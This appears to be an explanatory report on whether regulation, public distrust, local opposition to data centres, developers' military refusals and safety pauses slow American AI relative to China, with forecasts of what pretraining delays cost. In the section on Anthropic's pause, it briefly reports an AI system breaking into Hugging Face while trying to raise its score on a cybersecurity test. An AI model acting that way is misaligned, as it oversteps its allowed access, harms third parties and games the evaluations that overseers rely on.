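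When Jensen Huang complained about 50 new regulations, he was objecting to the number of laws rather than the burden of any one. Complying with a second or third state law takes less work than complying with the first, since a developer can reuse most of its documents. But the developer must meet the shortest deadline and the strictest audit in any state, and keep up with every amendment. A single national law with the same duties would save some of this work, which is one reason developers have supported attempts to override state laws.

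There is no sign so far that SB 53 slowed progress in the most advanced AI models. On Epoch AI's index, the best American score rose by about eight points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 by July 2026, which is close to the usual rate of 14 points a year. The index is far too coarse to detect a delay of a week or two per model. The New York and Illinois laws hadn't yet taken effect, so any influence they had could only have come from companies acting in anticipation.

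### China checks chatbots first

China regulates AI. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details of those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In January 2023 the government added rules for synthetic media. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for chatbots that could influence public opinion. They also require AI output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state.

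A technical standard from February 2024 turns these principles into tests. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The last requirement prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics, history or any other subject a censor might object to.

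Running a few thousand questions through a model costs almost nothing compared with training a large one. Writing the questions, filtering the training data and waiting for officials cost more. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that CAC officials also put their own questions to the models. An employee of one company said the company failed the first time without getting a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

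The earliest Chinese chatbots reached the public about five months after they were unveiled. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August. Alibaba presented Qwen on 11 April and opened it on 13 September. Ernie Bot became public 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, so most of the wait was for the rules rather than for a review under them. Baidu and Alibaba probably also used the time to improve their products.

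Registration later became routine, and the CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. By January 2025, DeepSeek could offer R1 in its own chatbot on the day it published the weights.

Apple had a much longer wait. These are the main steps in the Chinese launch of Apple Intelligence:

- October 2024: Apple released the first features in the United States. Because China restricts foreign AI technology, Apple had to find Chinese partners and chose Alibaba and Baidu.
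- July 2026: The CAC registered Apple Intelligence for public use, according to iClarified's *Apple Intelligence Registered for Public Use in China* (2026).
- September and October 2026: Apple also needed the industry ministry's approval for the phones themselves. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a licence renewed on 29 September for Apple's folding phone listed the registered AI models.
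- 4 November 2026: Developers received a test version that uses Alibaba's Qwen, with a public release planned for December, as TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) reports.

If Apple keeps to that date, Chinese iPhone users will have waited 26 months, at least four times as long as Europeans. Their version will leave out Siri AI and an image generator and limit the writing tools, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Apple must also get the Chinese government's approval for updates to the models.

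Apple's registration number may indicate how much of this time it spent waiting for the CAC. The number begins with the digits 20250616. Qwen's contains 20230901, and Alibaba opened Qwen to the public shortly after 1 September 2023. If Apple's digits are also a date, its application had entered the system by 16 June 2025, 13 months before the CAC announced the registration. Apple could have spent the months before that finding partners and adapting the software.

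The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the application had stalled because of the trade war with the United States. Content rules don't explain such a long wait, since hundreds of Chinese services registered during it. Apple's case is therefore better evidence of how China treats foreign companies than of how its AI rules affect Chinese ones. Huawei and other local phone makers sold phones with AI features throughout, so Chinese consumers could buy those instead, and Apple's rivals gained from the delay.

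Officials have also eased the rules for Chinese developers. The CAC's first draft of the Interim Measures, from April 2023, required training data and AI output to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. The final version calls for effective steps to make both more truthful and accurate. It also exempts research and products that aren't available to the public in China, so a company can train a frontier model, use it internally or sell it abroad without registering it as a public service. Since 2024, apps that just use a registered model have needed only a simpler local registration. In 2025, the State Council dropped a general AI law from its yearly legislative plan.

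Other duties have increased. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in its metadata. A revised cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and raises some fines. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including measures against addiction. China's rules are thus lenient towards research but strict about what reaches the Chinese public.

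### From a delay to a growth rate

Records like these can show that a product reached a particular market late, and sometimes which law delayed it. They can't be used to calculate a national average because the cases aren't a random sample, since launches that happen on schedule rarely make the news. Companies also have good reason to blame regulators for delays partly caused by unfinished software or missing translations, and regulators have as much reason to deny any responsibility.

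Delaying a product's use also doesn't necessarily delay its development. Apple's engineers could keep improving Siri AI while Europeans waited for it, and a French bank could still use ChatGPT. The wait would slow frontier AI development only if Apple lost revenue or user data that it needed for the next version.

Even a delay that affects every frontier model needn't lower a country's rate of progress. If American models improve by 14 points a year and a new law delays each release by one month, the public frontier will be about 1.2 points lower than it would have been, but it will still rise by 14 points a year. If the delay grew by another month every year, the rate would fall to about 13 points a year. To tell a fixed delay from a growing one, researchers would need to know when developers finished their models as well as when they released them, and developers seldom publish the completion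 dates.

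## Public attitudes and cultural explanations

Jensen Huang blamed Western "cynicism" as well as Western regulation for slowing the West. Cultural explanations like this are usually too vague to refute, but four common ones can be tested:

1. Western publics distrust AI. This is Huang's complaint. If distrust slows a country, its companies should build or sell less AI than companies in similar countries with more trusting publics.
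2. Western societies would rather object than build, as the technology analyst Dan Wang argues of the United States in *Empire of Engineers* (2025). If so, objectors should stop or delay American projects that China would have finished.
3. Chinese companies work longer hours. Michael Moritz of the investment firm Sequoia Capital argued this in the Financial Times in 2018. If hours matter, the companies that work longest should improve their models fastest.
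4. Western thinkers dwell on catastrophe. US Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". If worrying slows developers down, the most worried ones should fall behind.

### What people told the pollsters

The most useful survey for comparing China with the West comes from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which paid for part of it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, just over 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents read a short definition of AI, then answered questions about either AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI for hiring and promotion, assigned at random. People counted as trusting AI if they were at least somewhat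 willing to rely on its output and share information with it.

| | Willing to trust AI | Current laws are adequate (out of 7) | Worry in 2022 (out of 5) | Worry in 2024 (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 68% | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| United States | 41% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| France | 33% | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Germany | 32% | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Chinese respondents trusted AI much more than Western respondents did, but in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, they were exactly as worried about it as Americans. The gap in worry opened within two years, which is too fast for an old cultural difference to be the main cause. The gap in trust is older, but Chinese people's willingness to rely on AI also fell between the two surveys, from 5.3 to 4.9 out of 7, slightly more than the American fall from 4.2 to 3.9.

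In the polling company Ipsos' annual survey for 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that in 2026, 35% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 10% a positive one, while most thought the effect was mixed. Of the 32 countries surveyed, the United States had the largest share of people who expected AI to make their country's economy worse. Canadians, Australians and Britons were also unusually nervous, so some of this pessimism may be specific to English-speaking countries rather than the West as a whole. According to Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), attitudes shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived, and have barely changed since.

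Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries but not China. About half of adults surveyed in the United States, Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. No more than three in ten were mainly excited in any country.

The wording of survey questions affects how pessimistic people appear about AI. Pew asked whether concern or excitement was stronger, so someone who is very excited but slightly more concerned counts as concerned. Gillespie and colleagues asked about each emotion separately and found that 61% of people in rich countries were optimistic and 64% were worried, so at least a quarter were both.

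### How reliable are the Chinese answers?

Online surveys in China miss many older, poorer and rural people. In the Melbourne sample, 76% of Chinese respondents had a university degree, compared with 56% of Americans. China's 2020 census found that only about 15% of the population had any higher education, including shorter college courses. People over 65 made up 10% of the sample but 17% of the population. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries persisted when they controlled for age and education. Those controls help, but they don't measure the opinions of people who don't take online surveys.

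The sample probably exaggerates the gap in trust, but only an extreme sampling error could account for all of it. If the survey represents only half of Chinese adults, and 68% of that half trust AI, trust in the other half would have to be as low as 14% for the national figure to match the American 41%.

Chinese respondents may also avoid criticising something their government promotes. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this caution in 2024 with a list experiment. They gave one group several harmless statements and another group the same statements plus a sensitive one, and asked people only how many they agreed with. The difference between the groups' averages shows the share who agree with the sensitive statement without revealing any individual's answer. About 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but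 only 50% to 70% did in the list experiment.

Caution on that scale could explain the whole 27-point gap in trust between China and the United States, but its effect on questions about AI is probably far smaller, because complaining about a chatbot is much safer than opposing the Party. The effect may be larger for the question about whether current laws are adequate, because respondents who give a low score are criticising the government.

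People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". An American respondent may think of an automated rejection letter, while a Chinese respondent may think of an app that translates menus. Giving everyone the same definition and spreading the four subjects evenly across each country reduce this problem, but people still answer from their own experience.

### Culture, or income and politics?

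China also differs from the West in income, recent growth, media and government policy, any of which could make people more trusting of AI. Income, or something that goes with it, seems to matter a lot. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. That 18-point difference is two-thirds as large as the gap between China and the United States, and the American figure is slightly above the average for advanced economies. One possible reason is that AI is more useful where professionals are scarce. For example, a patient who can't see a doctor may have more to gain from a machine's diagnosis than one who has a good doctor.

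Broad labels such as "Eastern" and "Western" don't predict trust well. Most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent, but about half of people in Singapore trust AI, which is closer to the American figure than to the Chinese one. In Japan, only 28% trust it. Within Europe, the figures range from 25% in Finland to 54% in Norway, a wider gap than between the United States and China.

Recent growth could explain some of China's optimism, since many adults there have seen new technology arrive along with rising incomes. State media also present AI as a national achievement, and the AI Plus programme encourages people to use it. Because these factors occur together in China, comparing it with America can't show which matters most. Comparing Chinese provinces that grew at different speeds would be more informative, because their residents see similar national media.

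### Does distrust slow developers?

A distrustful public could slow AI developers by refusing to buy their products, blocking their data centres or demanding stricter laws. The evidence that customers refuse to buy is weak. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 37% to 66%, while Americans became more worried about AI and less willing to rely on it. Across all countries, people who expected more benefits from AI used it more, but the correlation was about 0.4, so expectations account for about 16% of the variation in use. Some of that may be because people learn the benefits by using AI.

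American developers also sell worldwide, so distrust at home affects only some of their customers. The United States leads in frontier AI even though only 41% of its people are willing to trust AI, while Nigeria, the most trusting country in the survey at 79%, has no frontier developer. Money, chips and researchers clearly matter more than public trust, although the United States might be even further ahead if its public were more enthusiastic about AI.

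Distrust may have more influence through politics. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans think federal AI regulation will not go far enough, while 27% think it will go too far. Looser rules might not make the first group more trusting. In the Melbourne survey, Chinese respondents were the most trusting of the five groups in the table and the most satisfied with their country's AI laws. Good rules may create trust, or people who trust their government may give high scores to both.

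### Engineers and lawyers

Wang's book *Breakneck*, published in August 2025, contrasts an "engineering state" in China with a "lawyerly society" in America. The economics website Econlib quotes Wang as writing that China "can't stop itself from building", while America "blocks everything it can". Wang notes that in 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership, had trained as engineers. He also emphasises process knowledge, the practical skill that workers gain by making things. China has more than 100 million manufacturing workers, about eight times as many as the United States.

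Wang doesn't want America to simply copy China. The book also covers the disasters of the one-child and zero-Covid policies, in which the state treated people as an engineering problem (China Books Review, 2025).

Grenville, an economist at the Lowy Institute in Sydney, points out that China is still poor and at a different stage of development. A country that lacks railways has more reason to build them quickly than one that already has roads and airports. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* (2025) calls the contrast between engineers and lawyers a false dichotomy, because law is a crucial part of American capitalism. It also cites the 1980s, when Japan was the rising rival and Americans worried about having too many lawyers. Japan's economy then stagnated for years, while the United States kept its lawyers and built the world's leading internet companies.

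*Breakneck* can also be criticized as too impressed by Chinese construction. *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of ‘Building’*, a review in the Made in China Journal, compares the book's enthusiasm to that of Lincoln Steffens, an American journalist who visited Bolshevik Russia in 1919 and said he had seen the future.

Wang's argument applies better to data centres and power lines than to AI models, since improving an algorithm doesn't require planning permission. But the United States, Wang's "lawyerly society", has received most of the AI computing power added since 2022. This is partly because it had access to the best chips, so construction may still become its bottleneck.

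Chinese people also object to projects near their homes. In 2007, residents of Xiamen protested against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it elsewhere. But Americans can sue or force a vote, while Chinese protesters depend on officials giving way. The difference between the two countries may therefore have less to do with what people want than with how easily they can stop a project.

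### Voting against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, some of them only advisory. Five towns in Ohio banned all data centres, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. That is enough to power and cool roughly 12,000 H100s, far fewer than a leading developer uses.

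Campaigners tend to put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win, so winning 40 out of 41 doesn't show that almost all Americans oppose data centres. But opposition extends beyond those towns. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

Voters worried about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, according to Trapnell and to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reported that candidates in Texas also attacked a tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state $3.3 billion. Most of these complaints are about having a large industrial site nearby, not about AI. In the Melbourne survey, by contrast, environmental harm ranked near the bottom of people's concerns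 about AI itself. The votes therefore fit Wang's description of America better than Huang's complaint about cynicism.

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same quarter (Fortune, 2026). Opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that $64 billion in investment was halted in the third quarter. The dollar totals fell after the first quarter, but the effect on construction may have grown because a cancellation does more damage than a delay.

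These totals are in dollars, so it is hard to tell how much computing power America has lost. A gigawatt of data centre costs very roughly $10 billion without chips and $40 billion with them. The $130 billion from the first quarter could therefore represent 13 gigawatts if the developers' budgets exclude chips, or just over three if they include them. By comparison, all the chips Nvidia was expected to make in 2026 need about 16 gigawatts.

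The totals also don't show how many projects moved elsewhere. If a town in Ohio rejects a 500-megawatt data centre and the developer builds it in Texas a year later, the country loses the capacity only for that year. If the developer had already applied in both places, the rejection might not delay the capacity at all. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, reported that total investment was still rising.

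State bans are harder to avoid than town bans. In the first quarter, legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. New York has since paused new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments restricting data centres before anyone has proposed one. If large states follow New York, finished chips could sit unused for lack of buildings, and local opinion would then slow AI development itself. China would be less exposed because it has ample electricity and residents have fewer ways to object.

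### Longer hours

The usual evidence for Chinese diligence is "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours including breaks. Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, called it a blessing in 2019. Many Chinese programmers disagreed and ran an online campaign that year called 996.ICU, implying that the schedule would put them in intensive care. China's Supreme People's Court declared it illegal in 2021. Chinese labour law normally limits the working week to 44 hours, or about 52 with the maximum overtime, so companies that impose 996 do so against the rules and many employees' wishes.

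American AI researchers can work long hours too. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told staff working on its Gemini models in 2025 that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity. A 72-hour week is 20% longer, but tired people make more mistakes, so the gain in useful work would probably be less than 20%.

Long hours may help explain how Chinese developers keep pace with far less computing power. Engineers can spend the extra time making software run faster on the chips they have, but they can't run an experiment while the chips are busy. Better methods or distillation could also explain the same progress. To separate these effects, researchers would need reliable records of hours at individual companies. Self-reported schedules are poor evidence because overworked staff and founders proud of long hours may both exaggerate.

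### Worrying about catastrophe

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their companies went on to build many of the best models, so a developer can worry about catastrophe and still lead. Acting on that worry could still slow a developer, for example if it refuses military work or postpones a model.

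Many people in China share this concern. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University signed the same statement. In the Melbourne survey, 67% of Chinese respondents were at least moderately concerned about AI's risks, the lowest share of any country. Job loss was among their main fears. In November 2023 the Chinese government joined the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But in practice, the tests China requires of its chatbots focus on political and other forbidden content.

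## Developers who refuse or delay work on ethical and safety grounds

AI developers with ethical worries can turn away customers, such as the armed forces, or hold back a model until they think it is safe. Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times in October 2021 that America would be unable to compete with China in 15 to 20 years' time, and called the outcome "already a done deal". He blamed sluggish innovation, the reluctance of companies such as Google to work with the state on AI, and long debates about ethics, according to Insurance Journal's *Pentagon Ex-Software Chief Claims China Has Already Won AI Battle* (2021).

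### A resignation over money

Chaillan had resigned a month earlier for other reasons. According to MeriTalk, he said "one of the main reasons" was missing funding for 2022, which would have paid for a first working version of a system to connect the sensors and commanders of all the armed forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine described weak support for this technology as what finally led him to resign. His letter also complained about "laggards" and "continuous and exhausting fights" for funding, according to TFiR, and Defense One (2021) adds that he wanted more time with his children. Fox News' *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China* (2021) reports that the letter mentioned China but stressed the size of the country's population.

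Even in the interview, some of his complaints had nothing to do with ethical objections. DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) reports that he described the cyber defences of some government departments as being at "kindergarten level". Those departments need better engineers and managers, regardless of Google employees' views on war.

According to The Washington Times (2021), Chaillan complained that people in the technology industry objected to helping the US military but had "no issues when their own companies do business with China". That may be inconsistent, but it doesn't show that their objections delayed anything. He also said they hadn't seen the classified information he had seen, so outsiders couldn't check his case.

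Chaillan's prediction about the next 15 to 20 years can't be tested until at least 2036. His claim that the race was already over looks wrong, because five years later the best Chinese models were still months behind the best American ones. The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) dismissed the claim within days. Chaillan soon told Fox News that he hadn't meant to admit defeat, so he probably meant "a done deal" more as a warning than as an assessment.

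### Google and Project Maven

Google's reputation for refusing military work comes mainly from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with AI, using Google as one of its suppliers. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in "the business of war", and some resigned. In June Google said it would complete its contract, which ran into 2019, but not renew it. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

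The Pentagon therefore had months to find replacements while Google was still working on Maven. Other companies, including Palantir, took over, and Maven became one of the US military's main AI programmes. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the change delayed the project, though new suppliers would have needed time to learn the system. The Pentagon lost only Google's help on this one project and still had access to American AI.

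Google's reluctance didn't last. In December 2022, Google and three other companies won a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. By the time Jensen Huang complained about Western cynicism in November 2025, the leading American developers were more willing to work with the military than they had been in 2018.

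### Anthropic's two exceptions

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models, which the company already supplied for its work, including classified work. The department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement on 26 February that the company could not give up these exceptions.

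The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that Anthropic challenged in court. Within hours, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI described limits similar to Anthropic's, saying that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

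The phase-out period suggests that the government expected a switch to take up to six months. The armed forces could keep using Claude in the meantime, but they had to test other models and adapt their software, which took people away from other work. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying everything except the two disputed uses, so most of this work resulted from the government's decision to end the whole relationship.

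These disputes can slow the military's adoption of AI without slowing the development of frontier models. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing power, so losing it wouldn't stop Anthropic from training its next model. Engineers who refuse to work on weapons can also keep improving models that the military later buys from somebody else.

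### Objections, budgets and the Chinese military

Google's protesters may not have been typical of the industry. Georgetown University's CSET surveyed AI professionals at American companies and reported in 2020 that most respondents felt positive or neutral about military-funded work. They were more willing to help with humanitarian projects than with combat, and those who were reluctant worried mainly about how the military would use their work. The sample was small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may also have changed some minds.

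Budget rules delay military AI even when suppliers are willing, and unlike one company's refusal, they affect every supplier. The Pentagon starts planning a year's budget about two years before it can spend the money. An official who finds a useful model today may therefore have to wait until several better ones have replaced it, unless an existing programme has money available. Chaillan's fights over funding fit this problem well.

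*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews articles in which Chinese defence experts discuss the difficulties their own armed forces have with AI. The experts worried about poor military data, unreliable communications and inadequate testing, and doubted that commanders could trust AI systems in battle. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. Its highly centralised command makes trust even harder, because officers may not want to answer for a decision that software made.

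Some of these experts may have exaggerated the problems to win funding for their research. But they were writing in Chinese for other specialists, so they had little reason to reassure Americans. Chinese companies are less free than American ones to refuse military work, which gives the army more suppliers but doesn't improve its data or its trust in what the suppliers deliver.

### Six weeks late

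Safety delays affect frontier models more directly than refusals of military work do. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

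*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the pause. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Other pauses had been less planned. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An AI system had broken into the website Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic also slowed down temporarily before its November decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

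Outsiders can't tell how much the November decision changed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic would have to show someone its original schedule to settle this.

### How six weeks become three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this was slightly too low. The estimated delay is short because Anthropic's research and development continues while pretraining waits.

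*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the group's model, in which capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each operation, and it rises as researchers find better methods. A training run that starts in January can use six more weeks of discoveries than one that starts in November. Developers can also use some of the run's chips for experiments before it starts.

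What the company loses is mainly the new model's help with research. A simplified calculation shows why that loss can be small. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction g compared with the model already in use. Going without it for 42 days then costs

delay = 42 × g ÷ (1 + g) days

The delay is about 2.4 days if the new model makes research 6% faster, 8.4 days if it makes research 25% faster, and 21 days if it doubles the speed. These speed-ups are illustrative, and the AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed.

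Researchers who go without a new model lose only the help it would add to what they already get from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Those figures put the speed-up from AI at roughly 1.7 times. If the next model raised it to 2 times, six weeks without that model would set Anthropic back about six days.

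How much time is lost depends heavily on what happens during the delay. If all research stopped, the full six weeks would be lost. The loss could also approach six weeks if a dangerous ability required a larger pretrained model rather than better use of an existing one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce an AI that can fully automate AI research. If they are right, postponing the next pretraining run won't slow progress much.

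*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a theory in which limits on computing power slow progress far more. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and predicts that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of that length. Progress that would have taken two years would then take four. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic postponed one run without reducing the number of chips it will have next year. A country that had to build data centres at half the speed for several years would be delayed much more.

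### Fourteen days may cost more than six weeks

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would not use each new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training. He suggested that the law should impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies. Lifland gives these estimates for the different delays:

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
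| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

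The delay from a 14-day wait adds up because the wait applies to each generation of models, and each generation helps to build the next. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations will follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter if researchers could keep making progress with the previous generation.

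In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Research doesn't slow down much because the older AI model is only slightly behind the newer one. Their estimates also come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't provide independent support for it.

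These figures also depend on companies applying the waits consistently. Lifland calls it generous to assume that a 60- to 90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. If small improvements were exempt, a company could keep using a series of slightly better models without triggering the rule.

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, so it regards a delay of two or three days in new capabilities as too little. For someone who worries about China, such a short delay is reassuring because it hardly reduces the American lead. But the length of the delay doesn't measure how much safety Anthropic gained. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the benefit can be large even if the next model is just as capable and arrives almost as soon.

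### What a delay takes from the lead

Most estimates of the American lead over China fall between three and eight months. The simplest way to judge a delay is to subtract it from the lead. In the table, three months is counted as 13 weeks, six months as 26 and eight months as 35.

| Delay | Left of a three-month lead | Left of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 11 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 7 weeks | 29 weeks |
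| 6 months | none; 13 weeks behind | 9 weeks |

A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead but about a sixth of an eight-month lead. A six-month delay would put America three months behind in the first case and leave it two months ahead in the second. If the AI Futures Project is right that postponing pretraining by six weeks sets progress back only three days, even a three-month lead would shrink by about 3%.

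The table describes delays to the whole American frontier, but one company can delay that frontier only by as much as it leads its nearest American rival. Suppose Anthropic is two weeks ahead of OpenAI and delays its next model by six weeks. If OpenAI continues as planned, the American frontier moves back by two weeks, and Anthropic falls four weeks behind OpenAI. A law that delays every company by six weeks moves the frontier back by the full six weeks, because no American rival can continue as planned.

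A company can also pause in a way that limits how much of its lead it loses. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause that ends if nobody else joins, during which researchers work on alignment or products. If a company with a three-month lead gave its rivals six weeks to respond, it would still be seven weeks ahead when it resumed.

### Copying, theft and catching up

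When American developers slow down, Chinese developers may slow down too, because some of their progress comes from distilling American models and adopting American methods. A delay may therefore shorten the American lead by less than the length of the delay. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project puts the raw lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped completely. That implies that Chinese developers would then advance at a third to two-thirds of their usual speed.

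If China progressed at half speed during a six-month American delay, the American lead would shrink by only three months. An eight-month lead would become five, and a three-month lead would disappear without China getting ahead. The delay would slow China less if American companies had already blocked most distillation. Their newer safeguards therefore make the lead harder to close, but they also make Chinese progress less dependent on America's.

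Delaying work to improve security can help a company even if it cares only about staying ahead, because theft can wipe out its lead at once. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead and has an even chance of losing its model weights, and with them its whole lead, to a Chinese rival. Its average lead is then four months. If it spends six weeks on security and cuts the chance of theft to 30%, its lead without a theft falls to about 6.6 months, but its average lead rises to 4.6 months. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument, since it thinks American companies are far from secure against state-backed hackers.

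Slower training can also leave a backlog of discoveries, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Researchers keep finding better methods during a limit on training, but the company doesn't use them until the limit ends, when it can make several improvements at once. Before then, somebody can steal or leak the methods, which would help rivals who never slowed down. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, asks whether a company that resumes training will return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been. If it catches up, the company loses little of its lead in the long run, but it must deal with faster progress after the limit ends.

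A lead helps safety only if the developer uses it to do something it would otherwise have no time for, rather than releasing every model as soon as possible. But a developer that uses up its whole lead can't delay again. Five six-week delays would take 30 of the 35 weeks in an eight-month lead.

The timing of a delay also matters. The AI Futures Project would prefer most of the slowdown to come late, when models are more dangerous but can also help more with safety research. But waiting is risky, because companies and governments may not agree that the critical moment has arrived until it is too late.

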